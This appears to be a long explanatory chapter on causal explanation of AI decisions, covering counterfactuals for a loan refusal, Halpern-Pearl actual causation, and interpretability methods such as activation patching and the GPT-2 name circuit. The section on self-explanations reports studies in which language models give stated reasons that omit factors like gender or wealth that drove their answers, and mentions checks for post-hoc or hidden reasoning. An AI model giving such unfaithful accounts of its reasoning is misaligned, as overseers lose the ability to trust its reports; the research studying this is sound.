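The dependence matters for Maya's own plans, but grouping does not tell her how much more she needs to earn. For that, she needs an equation for her savings. If she would save half of any extra income before applying again, a raise of 4,000 would add 2,000 to her savings and 4,000 + ½ × 2,000 = 5,000 to her means, which is enough. But if a better job required a move that cost 6,000 of her savings, and she saved none of the extra pay, she would need a raise of 8,000. The figure of 5,000 is correct if only the income entry changes, but neither of these plans requires a raise of that size. Baron notes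 that Karimi and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues have used structural equations to find counterfactuals.

### How counterfactuals affect beliefs about the world

People may also read a counterfactual about a model as a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* by asking 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine features, including having an advanced degree, owning an office plant and renting a penthouse.

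One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system used these features and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also saw a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each feature to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary.

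The counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend the changes than either other condition did (p < 0.001 for both), while the prediction alone made no significant difference (p = 0.74). But compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the counterfactuals did not significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary (p = 0.36). This suggests the counterfactuals affected beliefs about causes in particular. The effect was small, and group accounted for about 3% of the variation.

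Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and showed half of them a warning. For those who saw counterfactuals, the warning was that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe these correlations and not what causes higher salaries. Counterfactuals again increased the recommendations when there was no warning. The recommendations were significantly lower with the warning (p = 0.01), and no longer significantly different from those of people who had seen only the prediction. This time, the recommendations of people who saw only the prediction also differed from those of people who heard nothing about AI (p = 0.02), so counterfactuals may not be the only source of the mistake.

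The warning would need different wording for a loan. Tom's salary does not depend on what the system predicts, so buying a plant would change at most the prediction. The bank's model does decide whether Maya gets a loan, so she would be right to think that a higher income would get her one. But she would be mistaken to infer from the counterfactual that higher incomes make people more likely to repay.

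### A refusal with two sufficient grounds

Now suppose that Maya owes 30,000. Her means are too low and her debts are too high, and either would have been enough for a refusal. Let M = 1 stand for low means, D = 1 for high debts and R = 1 for a refusal, so that

R = 1 if M = 1 or D = 1

Lawyers often use the "but-for" test, in which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Maya's means and her debts were each enough for a refusal, so improving only one of them would not have changed the outcome. By this test, neither ground caused the refusal, which is hard to accept because nothing else was wrong with her application.

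Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, developed a definition of an "actual cause", a cause of one particular event, that handles such cases. In a given structural causal model and situation, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X did equal x, and the outcome did occur.
2. Some setting of other variables makes the outcome depend on X, so that changing X would prevent it. With X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur under this setting, or any part of it, even after restoring any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
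3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. If it combines several facts, no smaller combination meets the other conditions.

We can test whether Maya's low means are a cause of the refusal by setting D to 0. The model then refuses her if M = 1 and approves her if M = 0, so her low means are a cause. By the same reasoning, her high debts are also a cause.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified condition 2. Other variables may now be frozen only at the values they actually had. Since D was actually 1, setting it to 0 is no longer allowed, and changing M alone never leads to an approval. The cause is now the combination of low means and high debts, and each is only part of it. The definitions agree if the bank's rule is to refuse only applicants with both problems:

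| Definition | Either problem is enough | Both problems are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, one ground at a time | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's modification | Only the combination is a cause | Each is a cause |

Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. By that standard, his modified definition is the best one for Maya. She can learn from it that she has to fix both problems under one rule but only one of them under the other, whereas the earlier definition gives the same answer for both rules.

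The verdict also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Suppose the bank's software checks an applicant's means first and stops if they are too low. Let C = 1 if the debt check runs and fails:

C = 1 if D = 1 and M = 0

R = 1 if M = 1 or C = 1

In Maya's case, the debt check never ran, so C = 0. If we hold C fixed at 0 and raise her means, the software approves the loan, so her low means are a cause. Her debts are not a cause, because changing D makes no difference whichever variables we hold fixed. Woodward uses the same method in the example of Ann and Ben, where he holds fixed the fact that Ben did not throw.

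Software that always ran both checks would make the same decision about every applicant, so no experiment on the inputs could show whether Maya's debts played a part in her refusal. Someone would have to look at the code to find out. It may be true that her debts did not cause this refusal, but telling her so would be bad advice, because they would cause the next one as soon as her means improved.

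### What the asker already knows

A cause is not always a good answer to someone who asks for an explanation. In the second part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*, an explanation has to add to what the person already knows. They represent this knowledge as the set of situations the person considers possible. A fact explains the refusal to Maya if:

- the refusal occurs in every situation she considers possible
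- in each of these situations where the fact is true, it is sufficient to cause the refusal, in the sense of conditions 1 and 2 above
- no part of the fact would do by itself
- she considers it possible that the fact is true, but does not already know it

Suppose Maya knows the bank's rule but not the figures in its records. As far as she knows, her means were too low, her debts were too high, or both. Then "your means were too low" and "your debts were too high" are each an explanation. If she already knows that her means were too low, only the fact about her debts can explain anything to her, and if she knows both facts, nothing is left to explain.

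If the bank refuses only applicants who have both limited means and high debts, and Maya knows this, she can work out why she was refused. If the bank might also have refused her for another reason, such as a failed identity check, the explanation has to mention both her means and her debts, because neither could have caused the refusal without the other.

Most applicants know their own finances but not the bank's rule. Halpern and Pearl allow for this by letting an explanation include part of the causal model. Someone who knows that Mr. Johansson worked with asbestos may need to be told that asbestos causes lung cancer, while someone who already knows that may need to be told where he worked. For Maya, the useful fact may be the threshold of 50,000. A nearest counterfactual does not depend on what she knows, so it would be the same for her as for the programmer who wrote the rule.

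### Image classifiers

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a later version of this definition to images. The variables are the pixels and the classifier's label. A set of pixels explains the label "cat" if it meets two requirements, and no smaller set would do:

- Sufficiency: giving these pixels their actual values produces the label "cat" in every image under consideration.
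- Necessity: changing at least one of them, possibly together with other pixels, would change the label.

In practice, both requirements only have to hold with high probability.

An image's label usually has several explanations. The cat's ears and nose might be enough for the label, and so might its tail and hind paws, just as either of Maya's problems was enough for a refusal. Most tools report only one explanation. A highlighted patch therefore does not show that the classifier would have failed without it.

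An explanation of an absence has to cover more. Someone's high means do not fully explain why the bank approved their loan, because the bank would still have refused if they had had high debts. Similarly, an explanation of why a classifier found no brain tumor has to cover all the likely places for one. Tumors are also rare, so in a typical set of scans the label "no tumor" is very likely given almost any pixel value, and a single pixel could pass as an explanation. Chockler and Halpern solve this by considering only scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumor and by requiring probabilities very close to 1.

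Finding exact explanations takes too much computation, so tools approximate them. They rank the pixels by importance and add them in that order until there are enough to produce the original classification. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) presents one such tool, ReX. This approach does not work well for explaining absences, such as a classification of "no tumor", because a tumor could be anywhere and no pixel clearly ranks first.

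The result also depends on which images count as possible. Chockler and Halpern describe existing tools as using the original image and versions of it with some parts covered. Ears and a nose may be enough for "cat" when everything else is gray, but not when the background is a busy street. The definition makes this choice explicit but doesn't determine which choice is right.

### A model's stated reasons as a causal hypothesis

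Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses Maya and writes that her income was too low. The model could have written this plausible-sounding reason even if her income had not affected the decision. The reason is best treated as the hypothesis that the model would have been more likely to approve her if her income had been higher and everything else had stayed the same.

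Researchers can test such a hypothesis by asking the model to rewrite the application so that it would approve the loan, then submitting the new version in a fresh session to check that prediction. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used consistency checks of this general kind and found that the results varied with the type of explanation, the model and the task.

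Researchers can also change each factor themselves and compare its effect on the model's decision with how often the model mentions it. In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

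To measure this more generally, Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o list the concepts in each question and write versions with one concept changed or removed. They compared two quantities for each concept:

- its causal effect, which is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes (measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if nothing shifts)
- its implied effect, which is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence

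A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the model's explanations cite it. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, collecting 50 answers to each version of a question. The ranges are 90% credible intervals:

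| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and all of the models are now several generations old. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. The models nearly always answered that this could not be determined.

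| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations said that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the question did not mention wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught it not to choose between people whose social status it knew. GPT-3.5 almost never mentioned wealth either, yet it scored 0.72 on this question, compared with −0.34 for GPT-4o. A model can therefore score fairly high even when its explanations omit something important.

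Changing one concept at a time has the same weakness as the but-for test. If Maya's income and debts are each enough for a refusal, changing either one alone won't change the decision, so an explanation that correctly cites both would look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once, which would also help in Maya's case. They also report that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes when editing the questions.

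### Editing the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for the answer, so researchers can intervene on it directly. They could change "her income is too low" to "her income is sufficient", leave the application as it was, and let the model finish. If it still refuses, the decision did not depend on that sentence. This kind of edit can expose explanations that models produce only after the fact. According to Matton and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do this.

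Editing the reasoning and changing the factor test different things, and a model can pass either test while failing the other. For example, it might decide to refuse because of Maya's income before writing anything, and then truthfully write that her income was too low. Changing her income would change the decision, but editing the text would not.

The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose the bank submits two applications that differ only in gender, and then swaps the reasoning that the model wrote for them. In this invented example, the approval rates are:

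| | Reasoning written for the man | Reasoning written for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Man's application | 70% | 40% |
| Woman's application | 70% | 40% |

The decision depends entirely on the written reasoning, so the model passes the editing test. But gender still lowers the woman's chances by 30 percentage points, because it affects what the model writes. The reasoning might dwell on the woman's debts and the man's prospects without mentioning gender. In Woodward's terms, gender is a total cause of the decision but not a direct cause when the written reasoning is included as a variable. The bias would show up only if someone changed the gender in the application and let the model write new reasoning.

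An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret. The model may have corrected the new sentence because it contradicted the application, in which case it was using the text. The same reason may also appear elsewhere in the reasoning, so removing one copy makes no difference. When the decision does change, the text has an effect, but not necessarily because of what it means to a human reader. Lanham and colleagues also looked for reasoning encoded in a form that people cannot read. Rewording the text without changing its meaning is a useful comparison, because the decision should stay the same.

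## What ablation and patching inside a network show

Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning to test whether its answer depends on that reasoning, and they can edit the activations inside the network for the same purpose. Ablation removes or blanks an internal component, and activation patching replaces an activation with the corresponding one from another run. Both are interventions, so they can support causal claims that a probe cannot.

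Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, defend this approach with an analogy. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that does not mean the pond represents the word. They hold that an activation pattern represents a feature only if it meets three requirements:

- It carries information about the feature.
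- It influences the network's behavior in a way that is relevant to the task.
- It can be wrong about the feature.

A probe addresses only the requirement about information, but interventions can address all three, as experiments on Othello-GPT show. This small network was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and probes could read the state of the board from its activations. Researchers then changed the activations so that they represented an empty square as occupied. The activations now misrepresented the real board, and the network predicted moves that suited the altered one.

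### Ablation

The best-known research of this kind is on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. It usually assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers have used this task to develop and test most of the methods in this section.

The model has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a block that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. At the end, the network converts this total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The usual measure of success on the task is

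m = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

The model assigns "Mary" e^m times the probability of "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that m averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences with different names, places and objects. An m of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

To ablate a head, a researcher has to choose what to put in place of its output. Using zero can remove too much. Suppose a head outputs 9 for some names and 11 for others, and later layers rely on a value of about 10. Setting the output to 0 removes the information about the name but also disrupts those layers. Setting it to the average, 10, removes only the information about the name.

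The average also depends on which sentences go into it. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Ben gave a drink to". In the original sentences, one name always occurs twice, and solving the task requires that information. Averaging over those sentences would have preserved it.

Even an average activation may be a value that no real sentence produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that Chan and colleagues argued that replacing activations with either zeros or averages takes the model too far from activations that can occur. Another difficulty is that single neurons often help represent several concepts, so removing one neuron can affect all of them, as Millière and Buckner point out.

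### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a second prompt to supply the replacement. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. The right answer is now "John".
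3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the third run favors "Mary", the component carries information that affects the choice. The normalized recovery shows how much of the original preference the patch restores:

recovery = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

For example, if m is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted prompt and 0 after the patch, the recovery is 0.5. Researchers also call patching an interchange intervention, especially when they make a parallel change in a proposed high-level explanation.

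Patching can reveal only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find where the model distinguishes the two people, but not the components that lead it to expect a country's name, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

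The choice of metric matters too. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%, depending on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore generally prefer the difference in logits to probability when looking for components that each contribute a little. But in the example above, a patch that broke the model and made the logits for the two names equal would also score 0.5 on this metric. Checking the two logits separately helps to expose such cases.

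### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. For example, a drug may improve a patient's health directly and also cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, an intermediate step with its own effect on health. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as the intermediate steps.

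Let x be the original prompt and x′ the changed one. Let z and z′ be the activations that a component has on each, and let m(x, z) be the output measure for prompt x when the component's activation is z. The three effects are

total effect = m(x′, z′) − m(x, z)

direct effect = m(x′, z) − m(x, z)

indirect effect = m(x, z′) − m(x, z)

The direct effect is the change in output when the prompt changes but the component keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the prompt stays the same but the component takes the value it has under the new prompt. Activation patching measures the indirect effect. If x is the corrupted prompt and x′ the clean one, the normalized recovery is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

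Vig and colleagues measured proportional changes instead of differences. For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect was therefore 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the activation it had when the prompt contained "man".

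They also studied attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In GPT-2 small, changing the attention of 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The sum of the heads' separate effects was within about 11% of the effect of changing them all together, so these heads worked mostly independently, which is not true of every task.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that mediation analysis can provide a common framework for research on network internals. Its formula for an indirect effect covers both ablation and patching, because the replacement value can come from another prompt, an average or zero. Researchers still have to decide which components to treat as mediators. Whole layers are easy to test, but testing them reveals little about the computation. Directions in the activations can be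 more meaningful, but finding them requires an additional method.

### The GPT-2 name circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" by following a simple algorithm: find the names, rule out any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. They identified 26 attention heads that carry out most of this computation.

The analysis started at the output and worked backward using path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections unchanged. Ordinary patching lets a change spread through all later layers, so it cannot show whether a head affects the output directly or by changing another head.

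Three heads in the later layers had a large positive direct effect on m. They paid most of their attention to "Mary" and generally copied whichever name they attended to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Tracing further back, they found four heads that make the name movers attend less to "John". These four rely on earlier heads that detect the repetition.

The information passed between these heads was mostly about position. Changing the signal about where the repeated name first appeared produced at least 88% of the reduction in m that came from patching the four steering heads. Using a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This finding is more specific than a list of important heads because it identifies the information they exchange.

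If the explanation is right that the network detects a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should also cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

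When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit with averages, the circuit's 26 heads kept 87% of the original value of m. But the researchers left the MLPs in place. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit explains how the attention heads contribute but not how the rest of the network does. Joshi and colleagues add that such a result shows the effect of the chosen ablation on the tested prompts, and does not establish that the circuit is the only possible location of the behavior.

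Later researchers used the circuit to test new methods. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover it by patching one head at a time. They found at most one of the three name movers, whether they measured probability or logit difference, but every head they found belonged to the published circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automated the backward search, testing one connection at a time.

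*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the task to study the roughly 20% of prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. By then, newer models could describe the circuit because it had been published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints a response in which GPT-5 lists the circuit's main parts and identifies particular heads by number, though it wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic. An AI agent that "rediscovers" this circuit may be reproducing the published answer, so the circuit is a poor test of whether agents can explain unfamiliar networks.

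### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. Suppose an output Y depends on two components, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0):

| Experiment | Y = A or B | Y = A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | 1 | 1 |
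| Both on, then switch A off | 1 | 0 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 |
| Both off, then switch A on | 1 | 0 |

In the "or" column, A is sufficient but not necessary, like either of Maya's problems when each was enough for a refusal. An experimenter who only removed components one at a time would conclude that neither component matters. In the "and" column, A is necessary but not sufficient, so an experimenter who only restored components one at a time would conclude the same.

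The mediation formulas give the same result. In the "or" case, the total effect of switching everything on is 1, and with A as the mediator, the direct and indirect effects are each 1 as well. They add up to 2 because either route alone is enough to produce the full effect.

A component that is sufficient to restore the output may be only the last step of a longer process. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's saved activation is enough to restore the answer, because that activation already reflects the head's output, but restoring only the head does nothing if the word "Peace" is still missing. Breaking components one at a time identifies both the head and the neuron.

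### Compensation in real networks

Wang and colleagues found that the name circuit has backups. When they ablated all three name movers, m fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the most influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these closely resembled the name movers, while the others behaved in different ways. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not test this.

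According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues (2023) measured similar compensation and found that it made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head normally adds 2 to m, ablating it would lower m by only 0.6, less than a third of the head's contribution, because other components would add 1.4.

In Woodward's terms, such a head can be a strong direct cause of the output but only a weak total cause. Ablating the head while holding the backups at their original activations measures its direct effect. If the backups are allowed to respond, the ablation measures the total effect, which is what would happen if someone removed the head from the working model. A developer who wants to disable a behavior needs to know the total effect, while someone explaining how the model produced a particular answer needs to know which heads contributed to it directly.

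Backups also make it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. Suppose a network contains two identical circuits and either is enough for the task. A researcher who has found one of them can show that it performs perfectly by itself, but has still missed half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compared the average m that remained:

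incompleteness = |m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

If the researcher removes the whole circuit they found, the circuit has no components left to do the task, but the rest of the model still does it.

For the name circuit, the differences were small when K was chosen at random or was a whole class of heads. But a search for heads that would make the score large found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal m. The circuit therefore reproduces the behavior well under normal conditions but does not predict how the full model responds to every ablation. On an interventional account this is a serious gap, because the explanation should also get those responses right.

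### The dispute over patching directions

Researchers can replace just the component of a head's output along one direction in activation space, rather than the whole output. This is useful when a concept corresponds to a direction and not to any single neuron. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the network's output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

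Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

h₁ has no effect on the network's output. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose the current input is 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in the reading from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The reading is larger for an input of 5 only because h₁ is larger, but the patch adds equally to h₁ and h₂, so h becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the effect expected from patching the variable that stores the input, even though the patch leaves h₃ unchanged.

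This direction meets two of Millière and Buckner's requirements for representation, but it carries the information only through its h₁ half and has influence only through its h₂ half.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They patched between pairs of sentences that differed only in whether "Mary" or "John" came first, which should make the name movers attend to the wrong name. They used an automated search to find one direction in an MLP in the middle of the circuit and another in the residual stream. They measured the average fall in m as a share of its original value, so a fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

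| Patched activations | Fall in m | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part the network ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing a part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, and further tests showed that the heads known to send the position signal write to it. Patching a direction can therefore identify a variable that the model uses, but a change in output alone does not show that it has done so.

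Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as real facts about how networks distribute information across neurons. They also argue that the test for an illusion is faulty, because it rejects h₃ in the small network. Removing the part of the h₃ direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

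That figure depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as in the usual definition of a patch, makes the output 5 again. The same calculation for the suspicious direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without. So Wu and colleagues are right that this test does not single out h₃ in the small network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions, so the case for an illusion has to rest on GPT-2.

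Wu and colleagues consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, since their own method had reached about 85% on another task. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that the percentage of flipped answers can be misleading, because several components often contribute to the same answer. A component that shifts m by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself, because three such components together would change it.

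The two sides mostly agree that changing the activation along the MLP direction affects the output, but they disagree about what this shows. The evidence that the model normally uses this direction to track position is much weaker, because swapping the MLP's entire activation does not change the output in the same way. This could also happen if the MLP contained two position signals that normally cancel. But Makelov and colleagues found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Training did not produce those weights, so it is hard to see the direction as something the model learned to use.

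### Activations outside the normal range

No input can produce the patched values (3, 2, 1) in the small network, because h₂ is 0 for every input. Any patch can create a similar problem. Even if every activation comes from a real prompt, combining one component's activation from one prompt with the rest from another may produce a state that no prompt would. The network's response to that state is still a fact about the network, but it may not show how the network handles ordinary inputs. Attributions that depend on a model's predictions for impossible cases, such as pregnant men, have the same weakness.

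Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem in a popular way of corrupting prompts, which adds random noise to the numbers that represent key words. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, noise made certain middle layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as they did when the researchers swapped one real subject for another. In the name task, noise made a head that detects repeated names appear to harm performance. The head's normal attention pattern had largely disappeared, so the noise had probably disrupted the mechanism the experiment was meant to measure. They recommend swapping real words instead.

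Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that common interventions often move activations away from those the network naturally produces. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others activate hidden pathways and change behavior in ways that would not normally occur. For methods trained to find the directions to patch, they add a training penalty that keeps the patched activations close to natural ones. This makes harmful shifts less likely but does not rule them out, because an activation close to the normal range can still trigger an unusual response.

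### Faster methods for choosing what to test

Testing every component by patching requires at least one run for each. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but its MLPs contain 36,864 neurons, and newer models have far more. Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for speeding up the search in large models, estimates the effects from the slope of the output measure:

estimated change in m = (a(clean) − a(corrupted)) × slope of m with respect to a

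Here a is the component's activation, and the slope comes from the corrupted run. One backward pass gives the slopes for all components.

The estimate is exact if m changes linearly with a, and can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose m stays at 0 until a reaches 1, then rises by one for each further unit. If a is 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, an actual patch raises m by 2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero. Patching the high-scoring components exposes those with misleadingly high scores, but misses any that were wrongly discarded for low scores. Researchers can get some idea of how many they missed by patching a random sample of low-scoring components.

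Anthropic's attribution graphs are a more ambitious way to generate hypotheses. *Circuit Tracing* introduced them in March 2025, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from sparse features like those of a sparse autoencoder. For a single prompt, the graph shows how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested proposed mechanisms by changing features in the original model.

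In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model used an intermediate step, because the intervention produced the specific answer the hypothesis predicted.

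The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The examples therefore do not show how often an intervention would confirm a typical graph. The graphs also contain error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, and they take as given which positions each attention head attends to. In the name task, a graph could show that a head copied "Mary" but not why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which is most of what the name circuit explains. A follow-up from July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to identify the pairs of features that lead a head to attend to a particular position.

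## High-level explanations and the problem of several passing the same test

Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku tested one intermediate step. A high-level explanation is the larger claim that a whole algorithm with named variables describes what a network does. To test it, researchers need a rule for translating the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They usually choose this rule themselves, and with enough freedom they can make very different algorithms pass the same test.

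### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues extended to cover neural networks, defines what a correct translation has to achieve. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. The translation has two parts. One, τ, turns states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and the other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as

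τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention that ω covers. Someone who intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result must get the same answer as someone who translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. The translation usually discards detail, since several neurons can correspond to one variable.

Take a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

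1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 (the source) and save the activations that supposedly store S. In the algorithm, S is 9.
2. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 (the base), but replace those activations with the saved ones.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, which gives 9 + 3 = 12.

If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the replaced activations have no effect, and an output of 15 would suggest that they store the total of all three numbers.

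This pair of inputs is a weak test by itself. Each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so replacing any two of them gives 12. If the source is 4 + 5 + 9 instead, replacing the sum of the first two still gives 12, but replacing the sum of the last two gives 1 + 14 = 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of replacements after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

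When an algorithm's accuracy is just below 100%, we can keep it or add exceptions to improve the fit. For example, if the network treats one pair of different inputs as the same, an algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit perfectly. Geiger and colleagues discuss reasons for keeping the simpler algorithm, which lets us describe the exception as the network's mistake.

Causal scrubbing, which Geiger and colleagues express in the same framework, mainly tests changes that should make no difference. If the network uses the first two numbers only through their sum, replacing the activations for S in the run on 1 + 2 + 3 with those from 2 + 1 + 9 should leave the output at 6. Researchers make many random replacements that the hypothesis allows and measure how much of the network's performance remains. A vague hypothesis can pass this test because it allows few replacements. Interchange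 interventions also test whether the output changes to a particular new value.

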